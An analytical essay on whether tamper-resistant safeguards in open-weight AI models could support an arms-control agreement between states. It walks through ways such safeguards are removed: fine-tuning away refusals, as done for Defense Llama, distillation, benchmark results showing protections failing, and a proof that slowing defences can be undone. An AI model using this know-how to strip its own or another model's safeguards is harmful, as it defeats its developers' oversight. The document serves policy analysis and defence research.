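# What an AI agreement gains when released models are harder to convert: delay, detectability or deterrence

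## Released models and the idea of making them harder to convert

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights and then copy, run or alter the model. That includes states as well as the criminals and terrorists who are the usual worry. A state that has promised its rivals not to build certain military AI systems could start from a finished civilian model instead of training one from scratch.

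Conversion means turning a civilian model into a system that an agreement prohibits. A conversion barrier is anything that a developer builds into a released model to make conversion harder. A barrier that stops a lone hacker may do little against a state, which has money, chips and specialists. But a barrier that a state can overcome may still be enough for an agreement. The other parties need to find out in time that the state is breaking its word, and the extra work of conversion might help them do so.

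### Open weights and fine-tuning

Developers build a large model in two stages. During pre-training, they gradually adjust the model's weights using a vast body of text or images until it has learned general patterns. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next word. Fine-tuning is further training of the pre-trained model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper from OpenAI on AI and international security, gives a military example. Pre-training may leave a model able to recognize objects in general, and fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data could then teach it to spot the movements of an adversary's missiles. Pre-training is the expensive stage, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the resulting general skill for free.

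A developer that keeps its weights private usually offers the model through an online interface, where it can monitor use, patch the model when a hazard comes to light, or withdraw it. It loses these abilities once it publishes the weights. Taking the files off a website doesn't remove copies already downloaded, and users can switch off any filter that runs alongside the model. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that use and modification then continue without the developer's oversight. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that there are thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

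*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, an opinion piece (Hedlin, 2026), cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Most of the capable open-weight models come from Chinese developers. An agreement that relied on barriers to conversion would therefore need developers in more than one country to build them into their models, since a state looking for a model to convert will pick the easiest one that is good enough.

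A user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that developers can at most hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Tamper-resistant safeguards are barriers meant to survive changes to the weights, and they aim to bring the effort of removal closer to that of full retraining. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this goal as promising but so far unmet. A barrier adds to the conversion cost, which is the computation, time, data, expertise and money that the least demanding route to the prohibited system requires.

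### Why some technologies resist agreement

Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to limit missiles and warships but not cyber weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute much of this difference to the technology itself. They argue that an agreement must let each state see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it learns secrets it could exploit in a war. The severity of this trade-off depends on two properties of the technology.

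Distinguishability is how easily an outside state can tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe score it on four attributes:

- Physical properties. A warship differs from a cargo vessel in size, shape and material, while a pathogen is microscopic whoever grows it.
- Development pathway. If the civilian and military versions come out of the same equipment by the same methods, a civilian program gives cover to a weapons program.
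- Deployment patterns. By the 1970s the superpowers launched their space rockets from large above-ground centers and kept their missiles in silos at isolated ranges.
- Speed of conversion. The longer a state takes to turn civilian assets into military ones, the longer other states have to notice.

Integration is how widely a technology has spread through a state's armed forces and economy. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector can learn by accident about the host's other capabilities. Nuclear work is separate from everything else, so an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. But an inspector at a civilian drone factory may learn a good deal about the host's capacity to produce military drones, including kinds that the agreement does not cover.

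Vaynman and Volpe combine the two properties to sort 24 weapon technologies into four zones. Five of the technologies (rockets, space systems, biotechnology, drones and firearms) appear twice because they changed character over time, which brings the total to 29 episodes.

| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | What states achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | High | Low | 2 | Agreements on long-range missiles after 1970 and on weapons in space before then |
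| Detection constraint | Low | Low | 6 | Intrusive inspection for nuclear and chemical technology; nothing for early rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
| Disclosure constraint | High | High | 16 | Limits on warships, aircraft, artillery and others, which states checked with their own intelligence or with restricted inspections |
| Dead zone | Low | High | 5 | No agreement on cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones or space systems since 1970; a biological weapons ban without verification |

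In the dead zone, states need close inspection because they cannot otherwise tell what they are looking at, but they refuse it because it would expose too much. American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989 for this reason. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections which might help would disclose too much.

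Space rockets and missiles, by contrast, became easier to tell apart, which makes them the more useful precedent for anyone hoping to raise distinguishability. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force, so the United States asked for on-site inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks ended. Within a decade space rockets had grown larger to lift heavier payloads, and missiles had moved into hardened silos. American analysts could now distinguish them, the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides signed limits on long-range missiles. Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets more than any improvement in satellites. They attribute that change to the differing needs of space exploration and the missile force. A conversion barrier would be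 an attempt to create a similar difference deliberately, in a file that looks the same from outside whatever its owner does with it.

Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 of the 29 episodes, but they scored the technologies and judged the fit themselves, with only "high" and "low" to choose from. Chemical technology and post-1953 biotechnology receive identical scores (low distinguishability, low military integration, high civilian integration) but fall in different zones, one with an intrusive inspection regime and one with none, so the scores evidently leave something out. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology narrows what negotiators can agree on, not that it settles the outcome.

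AI is not among the 24, because the study covers stand-alone weapons and the platforms that carry them, and excludes technologies that only enable or improve other arms. The study extrapolates to AI in its conclusion, arguing that efforts to control it face insurmountable problems. Military AI systems will look like their civilian counterparts, with any sign of their purpose buried in code, and AI will spread through both military and civilian use. As an alternative, the study suggests rules on behavior, whose effects other states can observe, though they could react only after the damage is done.

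*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper arguing against a race to build superintelligence, accepts the pessimism about verification for AI in general but holds that a superintelligence project would stand out, because it would need the very largest data centers, which satellites can see. The paper concedes in a note that the argument weakens if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less computation. The argument also doesn't extend to fine-tuning a downloaded model, which doesn't need a giant data center. AI mostly lacks physical evidence of this sort. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that the established methods of arms control verification rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and finds no equivalent for AI systems.

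### Hickey's claim about conversion costs

Hickey applies the theory to foundation models, large models trained on broad data that serve as a base for many tasks. He rates how easily military and civilian purposes can be distinguished at each stage, from inputs to use. Algorithms score very low and data low, since both purposes rely on the same methods and much the same data. Computing power scores slightly higher, because observers can at least track chips and see large installations. Military hardware scores high. The models themselves get harder to classify as they become more general, because abilities such as long-term planning are useful to both a general staff and a company.

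Hickey's central variable is the cost of converting civilian capabilities into military ones. General models lower that cost, and open-weight models lower it further, because users can change the weights and undo the developer's safety measures. Hickey argues that higher conversion costs make civilian technology harder to repurpose, and so make civilian and military deployments easier to tell apart. He counts time among these costs and reasons, as Vaynman and Volpe do, that slow conversion gives others longer to distinguish the two.

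If Hickey is right, a developer who makes a model harder to convert also helps arms control, but there are reasons to doubt this. The costs on his list include research for the military application, pairing the model with weapons hardware, testing it in military conditions and making it work with existing defense systems. A barrier inside the model doesn't directly raise any of these. It raises one other cost, and if that cost was small to begin with, even a large percentage increase may not noticeably change the total. Hickey himself thinks limits on weapons platforms are more workable than limits on models.

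The other difficulty is that cost and visibility are different things. A team can spend a great deal of time and money in an ordinary office building without anyone abroad noticing. Vaynman and Volpe's window of observation helps only if there is something to observe while it stays open, and Hickey offers no measurement of how much distinguishability a given increase in cost would bring. His claim runs together at least three separate ones:

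- Delay: a barrier gives the other parties time to respond, provided that some alarm reaches them early in the conversion and that the added time is long enough for them to act on it.
- Detectability: a barrier forces the work up to a size that monitors can see, provided that the cheapest route left to the state needs a facility above the detection floor, the size below which outside monitoring stops being reliable.
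- Deliberateness: a barrier strips a violation of its innocent explanations, provided that nobody doing permitted work would have reason to break it and that the other parties can establish that someone did.

A barrier can provide delay, detectability or deliberateness without providing the other two. One barrier might add six months of patient work by a small team, which delays conversion but gives satellites nothing to detect. Another might require thousands of chips for three days, which is perhaps visible but would be over before anyone could respond. A barrier that takes an afternoon to remove adds neither meaningful delay nor a physical footprint, but it might still make it hard to claim afterwards that the conversion was an accident. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, delay affects the speed of conversion, detectability affects physical properties, and deliberateness affects the development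 pathway. A barrier in the weights doesn't change deployment patterns, because it doesn't affect where an army installs the finished system.

### Two states and a downloaded model

Suppose that two rival states, A and B, have agreed not to specialize general AI models for designing biological weapons or for battlefield target selection (choosing what to strike and in what order). Both may use AI for anything else, and both do. A has downloaded a capable open-weight model and says it is for hospitals and logistics, which may or may not be true. B has satellites and intelligence services but no access to A's computers.

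No such agreement exists. In late September 2026, as the American and Chinese presidents met, Hedlin still wrote that the two countries might "eventually" cooperate on safeguarding models. Open-weight models are at least a plausible subject for negotiation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists managing their risks as an area of mutual interest, because the models cross borders, allow misuse that nobody can monitor, and are beyond any single developer's control.

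Of the two prohibited purposes, a developer could do more about biological-weapons design than about target selection. Biological-weapons design depends on specialist knowledge that a developer might be able to separate from the rest of what a model has learned. As Hickey recounts, the American executive order of October 2023 singled out biology by setting a lower reporting threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data than for general ones. The separation would be imperfect, since vaccine research and weapons research overlap. Target selection depends on more general abilities, such as recognizing objects in images, combining reports from many sources, ranking options and planning ahead. Civilian customers want all of these, so removing them would remove much of what makes the model worth downloading.

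### Two rules of arithmetic

Comparing a barrier with what a state can afford requires a unit of effort. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and totals of FLOP measure how much computation a training run uses. The usual approximation, taken here as an assumption, is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words or word fragments in the training data, counted again each time the model trains on them. Active parameters are the weights used to process a given token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. The six is made up of two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to process the token and about four more to work out how each weight should change.

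To convert FLOP into chips and days, we also assume that one Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centers, delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second. This figure is based on a rated peak near 10^15 and allows for the time a chip spends waiting for data. At this rate, one H100 does about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. An H100-equivalent is the same computing capacity in whatever chips a state owns.

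Pre-training a hypothetical model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 78 days on a thousand H100s. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens would take 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or about half a day on one H100. Pre-training therefore takes 150,000 times as much compute as fine-tuning. If a barrier made fine-tuning take a hundred times as much compute, it would need about 52 chip-days, or less than a week on eight chips. These figures exclude failed attempts, data collection and testing the result.

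## What conversion costs a state

A barrier in a released model obstructs one way of getting a prohibited system, and a state usually has others. State A, which has promised B not to build a target-selection model, could reach one by five routes:

- Altering the protected model. A downloads the model, overcomes the barrier and fine-tunes what is left.
- Taking an unprotected model. A fine-tunes some other open-weight model that has no barrier and is good enough.
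- Using its own laboratories. A developer based in A still holds the original weights of its models, from before it added any barrier, and can hand them over.
- Copying through answers. A puts a great many questions to a strong model and trains a second model on the replies, a technique that engineers call distillation.
- Training anew. A pre-trains a model of its own.

The conversion cost is the cost of the cheapest route. Suppose that altering the model would cost *a* without a barrier, that the barrier adds *b*, and that the cheapest of the other four routes costs *m*. Then

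conversion cost = min(*a* + *b*, *m*)

As long as *a* is less than *m*, the barrier raises the conversion cost by *b* or by *m* − *a*, whichever is smaller. If another route was already cheaper, the barrier adds nothing. Researchers measure *b* when they test a safeguard, but an agreement can't gain more than *m* − *a*, however large *b* is.

The comparison holds only if all the routes lead to an equally good system. If the unprotected model is weaker, the cost of using it includes the extra training needed to catch up, and if the state can't afford enough training, it can't use that route. States may also compare routes by measures other than money. A state in a hurry compares them by time, and a state that fears detection by satellite compares them by the size of the facility. The next-best route limits a barrier's effect on each measure, so a barrier can't delay a hurried state for longer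 than its next-fastest route takes.

### Illustrative prices for State A

In this example, with invented prices, altering the model costs A $200,000 without a barrier, mostly in salaries, and the barrier adds $5 million. Fine-tuning the original weights from a domestic laboratory costs $300,000, adapting an unprotected model $500,000, copying $2 million and training a new model $20 million. For scale, if an H100 costs $2 an hour, the computation alone for the pre-training run in the earlier example (78 days on a thousand chips) comes to about $3.7 million. A would also pay for data, staff and failed attempts.

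| Situation | A's cheapest route | Conversion cost | Gain from the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier on any model | Altering the model | $0.2 million | None |
| Barrier on one model; A has a laboratory | Original weights | $0.3 million | $0.1 million |
| Barrier on one model; A has no laboratory | Unprotected model | $0.5 million | $0.3 million |
| Barrier on every usable open-weight model; A has a laboratory | Original weights | $0.3 million | $0.1 million |
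| Barrier on every usable open-weight model; A has no laboratory | Copying | $2 million | $1.8 million |
| As in the row above, but copying fails | Overcoming the barrier | $5.2 million | $5 million |

Against a state with its own laboratory, the $5 million barrier adds only $100,000 to the cost. Doubling the barrier to $10 million would change only the last row, and even there the cost could not exceed $20 million, because the state could train a new model for that amount. If A has no laboratory, the agreement gains more when the remaining developers protect their models than when the first developer improves its barrier.

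Whether copying works depends partly on who runs the model. A government can order a developer to cut off customers from a model the developer hosts. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the US Commerce Department required a license in June 2026 before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. But if A has downloaded the model, it can ask the questions on its own machines.

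How much copying helps A also depends on the kind of barrier. If the barrier only makes the weights hard to retrain, A can avoid it by training a different model on the released model's replies. If the developer has removed specialist knowledge, the replies won't contain it either, so A gets general skill but must supply the specialist part from its own data.

### What armies have done with civilian models

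Armies and their suppliers already adapt civilian models, and their published work gives some idea of *a*, the cost of altering a model without a strong barrier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe one of the clearest cases in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*. They come from two Beijing universities and the Academy of Military Sciences, the research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). They fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from the American company Meta, on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online. The resulting model, ChatBIT, answers military questions.

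The training probably took very little computation. If each record ran to 500 tokens and the training passed over the data three times, it took 6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^8), or about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100 could do that in eight hours, for $16 at the price assumed above. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reports that Meta pre-trained the model on one trillion tokens, which would have taken about 6,700 times as much computation. Cheung also points out that Meta's license forbade military use but did not prevent it.

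It is much harder to tell whether ChatBIT is useful. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot built on the same Meta model, on measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher, on scales that usually run to 100. That gain is small, and matching a reference answer is very different from helping an intelligence analyst. Cheung gives examples from the paper, such as a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that ChatBIT got right and Vicuna got wrong, but names no unit that uses ChatBIT.

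Cheung also describes work at two Chinese state arms companies. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2, a later Meta model, to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, which improved the score in their own simulation by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at the arms maker Norinco explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training exercises. Neither project shows how the model would perform against a real opponent.

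The American counterpart is Defense Llama, which the data company Scale AI made from Meta's Llama 3 and announced in November 2024. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) lists military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy among the training data, but does not give the amount of data, the computation or the cost. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024) reports that the work took about a year. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, so Scale AI can have spent at most seven months of that working with it.

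Scale AI had to overcome a weak barrier to build Defense Llama. Dan Tadross, who runs the company's federal business, told DefenseScoop that commercial models refused some questions about planning for war and might tell an officer to seek a diplomatic solution instead. His team used ordinary fine-tuning to reduce the refusals. In a demonstration, Tadross asked which munition to use against a hardened building near a civilian one. Defense Llama answered at length, while another commercial model declined. The demonstration showed that the refusals had gone, but it didn't establish that the advice was good. Tadross said that some combatant commands had access but wouldn't name the units or the networks. Meta also supported the project, and a military with the developer's cooperation has little need to break a model's safeguards.

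More recent reports from China concern domestic models. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes an October 2024 patent application in which a Norinco research academy proposed to fine-tune ChatGLM, an open Chinese model, using nine datasets that included intelligence reports and guidelines on tactics. An application from the Academy of Military Sciences two months later mentions both Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. A Chinese contractor also claims to have supplied the PLA with an intelligence model built on DeepSeek. Haver didn't check the technical claims, warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate, and is unsure how effective any of this will be.

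Procurement records give more examples of Chinese military interest in released models but little detail about their use. Citing Reuters, Taiwan News counts about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organizations in 2025 that mention DeepSeek. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, whose Republican chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese models. The committees found a January 2026 notice for servers that would support work with Qwen and DeepSeek on a command system, and a July notice for DeepSeek on a cyber training range. They identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek on such a range. Tenders may also go unfulfilled. According to Taipei Times (2025), Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had fulfilled a PLA tender for AI-powered robot dogs.

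Several of these buyers wanted a model that runs on an isolated military network, and didn't necessarily need it altered. A general model may already summarize reports or write software well enough, and a barrier to fine-tuning doesn't hinder a state that uses the model unaltered.

There is also evidence of copying. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military-linked researchers widely use distillation. Members of a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit wanted help with sensitive source code that they couldn't entrust to a foreign model, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code and trained a domestic model on the summaries. The domestic model runs entirely inside Chinese military networks. GPT-3.5 was already old when they published in 2025,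 which suggests that they didn't need the best model. Other cases in the review use distillation to shrink a model to fit on a drone, which needn't take anything from an American company.

The US military also gets models directly from their developers. The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's own AI platform opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, had 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, and then added ChatGPT and Grok. The number of users doesn't show how much they gain. A person familiar with OpenAI's side of the work said most military work is routine and unclassified, in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting. The agreement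 between A and B would allow nearly all of that work.

Anthropic's models are missing from the platform. The company had pressed the Pentagon to agree not to use them for autonomous weapons or surveillance. The two sides fell out, and in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon still has three other suppliers. A developer's refusal is a kind of barrier, and like the others it sets a state back only by the difference between that developer's models and the next supplier's.

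The Chinese government may have similar access to its own developers. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, the company behind ChatGLM, several times. As IANS notes, the committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, and didn't report what the visitors discussed. Still, a state that can get the original weights by asking a domestic developer has no reason to attack the protected version.

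### From a converted model to a fielded system

A converted model is a file, so to use it in war an army also needs some combination of sensors, networks, weapons and trained staff. The costs Hickey lists are those of putting these together.

Most of the projects above had not got that far. Scale AI offered Defense Llama for integration into command systems, so the integration still had to be done. The company was also helping the Pentagon develop a way to test such models. According to Business Wire, it combines benchmark scores with user feedback to identify models ready for military work. AsiaOne reports that researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences went further and ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Even a system that works may meet resistance. Colville's *The Central Military Commission on AI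 in the Army* summarizes an article by Chinese joint staff researchers who worry that commanders won't trust decisions they can't trace, and that a traditional military will be slow to change.

None of these projects published the cost of altering the model beside the cost of fielding it, so the two can only be compared by considering the kind of system. For a weapon, fielding must cost far more than altering the model. If A spends $50 million on putting a target-selection model aboard drones, and a barrier raises the conversion cost from $200,000 to $500,000, the total rises by 0.6 percent. Software that advises a planner at a desk might cost $1 million to field, and the same barrier would raise that total by 25 percent. A model that helps specialists design a biological weapon needs hardly any integration, because the specialists can read its answers directly. They would still have to pay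 for laboratory work, but they would have to do that without AI too. A barrier therefore raises the total cost by the smallest percentage for weapons that need special hardware, and by the largest for systems that consist of little except the model.

Weapons hardware is also easier for outsiders to observe than eight hours of work on one chip, which they would have almost no chance of noticing. Hickey points to the hardware's type, testing and deployment as clues to what a state intends. His example is Aegis, an American missile-defense system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles. The United States would probably have to change the hardware before Aegis could carry out long-distance attacks, whatever software it ran.

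Procurement tenders can also show how a military is using AI, as long as the state publishes them. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that three researchers, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, went through thousands of public PLA requests from a three-year period and found the PLA testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking and target acquisition. Tenders reveal less about the use of software. One of the notices in the House investigation asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, and another asked for servers to run the same two models for a command system. Someone who saw only the servers couldn't tell which of these uses they were for.

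So B is most likely to detect conversion through steps that a barrier in the weights doesn't make harder. B could watch for drone trials and read tenders whether or not A's model had a barrier. A barrier also makes the most difference for the systems with the least hardware to watch.

### States without a laboratory

Few states have a laboratory that can train a leading model. The others can't ask a domestic laboratory for a model's original weights or easily train their own, so a barrier to conversion might constrain them even if it doesn't constrain a great power. Even rich countries build on foreign releases, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Japan's largest model at its launch in March 2026, Rakuten AI 3.0, turned out to be an adaptation of DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model is an adaptation of Qwen.

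But a state without a laboratory can still take one of the many unprotected models. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an indicator of how eight leading developers handle their weights. Seven of them had released the weights of at least one model, and the institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in any of the releases it lists. Those releases include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok 1, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and GLM-4.6 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The indicator doesn't cover models that came out later, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

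For a state choosing among those releases, *a* and *m* are nearly equal. If Meta alone had protected Llama 4 Maverick, the state could have taken DeepSeek R1 or GLM-4.6 instead, and the barrier would have added roughly the cost of switching. Many users have already moved toward Chinese models. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable models.

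Even if every developer protected every release from now on, states would keep the unprotected copies they already have. Protection would hinder them only once those copies were too weak for the prohibited purpose, which depends on how fast newer models pull ahead and how much ability the purpose requires. Military researchers have so far been willing to use old models. The ChatBIT paper, for example, used LLaMA-13B, which was over a year old when the paper appeared. Universal protection would come too late to affect target selection if an old model is good enough for it, but could still matter for biological weapons if designing one takes abilities that no unprotected model yet has.

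A state without a laboratory might also have an ally with one, and the ally could give it the original weights. An agreement would have to forbid such transfers separately, because no barrier in the public release prevents them.

A barrier is therefore most likely to constrain a state that can't train its own model, has no ally willing to share one, and needs abilities that only protected models have. Neither the United States nor China is in that position. All eight developers in the institute's indicator belong to American or Chinese companies.

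## What current safeguards add to the cost

If a state can't get a model's original weights, and every unprotected model is too weak for the state's purpose, the conversion cost depends largely on *b*, the cost that a barrier adds to altering the protected model. Researchers have tried more than a dozen ways to build such a barrier into a language model, but in published tests most add only minutes of computation. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data seems to create a longer-lasting barrier, but it works much better for preventing help with biological weapons than with target selection.

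### How the safeguards work

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed releasing models that users could adapt to permitted tasks but not to a harmful one, even with full access to the weights. It called this task blocking. The developer has to name the harmful task in advance and have data that approximates it, because during training the developer simulates the attack and teaches the model to resist it. The paper's candidates for blocking range from creating neurotoxins to detecting people's race. The paper leaves the choice to the developer's values, whereas parties to an agreement would have to negotiate a list.

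TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, develops the same approach. Its training has two loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for a set number of steps. In the outer loop, the developer adjusts the original weights so that the attack on the copy would have achieved less. In simplified form, the training minimizes

errors on ordinary tasks + λ × the attacker's success after the simulated attack

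where λ sets how much ordinary ability the developer will give up for resistance. The simulated attack has a fixed length, and a real attacker can carry on for longer.

Other safeguards are meant to slow harmful learning. Fine-tuning moves a model's weights in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces the model's errors on the new data. A developer can weaken the signal that gives the direction, for example by training the model to respond to harmful text with internal noise. Or the developer can reshape the weights so that any step that isn't tiny wrecks the model. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) relates the number of steps to the curvature of the error surface, meaning how sharply the slope changes as the weights move. Under the best standard method, the number of steps grows with the square root of the curvature,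 so a surface 10,000 times more curved would require about 100 times as many steps.

Another group of methods lets the model learn harmful behavior but makes it lose its general ability as it does so. One of them, CTRAP, simulates a harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary questions with a fixed error message. If this works, an attacker who trains the model on harmful data ends up with a useless model.

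Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen methods of these kinds and found that each is built to resist only a limited range of attacks, such as a short simulated attack or a small change to the weights, and that nothing enforces the protection after release.

In data filtering, the developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model something new, whereas the other methods leave an ability in the model that the attacker can try to recover.

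### Tests of safeguards added after pre-training

Developers of safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but outside testers put the best methods at several hundred, according to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Such a gap can arise from how the tests are run. Zloczower and colleagues recount that in 2024 Qi and colleagues repeated the tests of TAR and of RepNoise, a method that relies on internal noise, and overturned the original conclusions by changing details such as the random seed, the training software or the data.

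TamperBench is an attempt to standardize tests of tamper resistance. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with published safeguards, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. An automated judge rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (refusal or useless) to 1 (specific and convincing).

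All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88 without a safeguard. TAR reduced that by 0.12, the largest improvement that Hossain and colleagues singled out, but the TAR version was already much weaker before any attack, scoring about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro compared with the original's 0.45. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes this as a general pattern, in which models tend to lose much of their knowledge and fluency when given safeguards that survive repeated fine-tuning.

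Hossain and colleagues also applied seven safeguards to three models. Four of the seven left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the unprotected level on the two chat models. Some did better against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2 percent of the data was harmful. Under that attack, a model protected by a method called Booster scored 0.56 for harmfulness with default settings and 0.07 after the researchers tuned them. Such protection might help against accidental damage, but a state can choose a stronger attack. The few tests on larger models showed no sign that size helps. Hossain and colleagues raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's harmfulness score to 0.93 with only 64 harmful examples.

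Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker keeps training. They applied six safeguards to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then trained each model three times through a set of 9,000 harmful questions and answers. Repeating this at three training speeds gave 72 runs on protected models, and every run left the model more harmful than it was at release. The average rise was 0.37 on the same 0-to-1 scale, though the smallest was only 0.02. At the highest speed, all six protected versions of Llama-3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected version finished at 0.528.

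One safeguard, VAA, did hold on one model. It kept Zephyr's harmfulness score at or below 0.07 throughout, but at release the protected model answered only 43 percent of general questions correctly, compared with 66 percent for the unprotected one. In some other runs, the attack itself made the model less capable. Qwen3 with VAA fell from 46 to 26 percent as it became more harmful. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once, with a single harmful dataset, so the individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. Their results also don't show whether VAA would have held on Zephyr under longer training.

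These harmfulness scores are also of limited use for an agreement between states, because they measure whether a model will answer harmful requests, which matters most when the attacker is a member of the public. Scale AI needed only ordinary fine-tuning to reduce refusals in Defense Llama, and a state would consider that one of the easier parts of conversion. The scores don't show how hard it is to give a model a military skill it lacks, or whether its answers would help a specialist.

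### A limit on slowing methods

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues developed SpecDef, a method for slowing conversion that has a mathematical basis. It rearranges the weights so that the model gives the same answers but ordinary fine-tuning fails. Applying it to a 20-billion-parameter model takes under 15 seconds and hardly changes scores on general tests. At a strong enough setting, a protected 8-billion-parameter model collapsed at every training speed tested when retrained on hazardous biology. Three more sophisticated training methods also failed to get around the protection.

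They then proved that an attacker who understands the protection can undo it. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, under standard assumptions about how networks are built. If the developer has multiplied the relevant quantity in the weights by *M*, an attacker who accepts a model *k* times as large can reduce the multiplier to

*M*^(1/*k*)

A multiplier of a million falls to a thousand if the model doubles in size and to a hundred if it triples. The attacker's cost grows in proportion to the size of the model, but the developer has to raise the multiplier exponentially to keep up. In an experiment on a small model, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 took a model about four times as large, and undoing one of 10 million took a model about ten times as large, with each training step taking 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Raising the multiplier a hundredfold therefore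 made the attacker's model about two and a half times larger.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also exclude attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch or distill one, which leaves out two of the five routes open to State A. They think slowing methods are useful for preventing accidents, which they distinguish from security against a determined opponent. In their view, even a barrier that required a substantial training budget would deter only attackers with little skill and few resources. They say it would not stop state actors who wanted to develop weapons.

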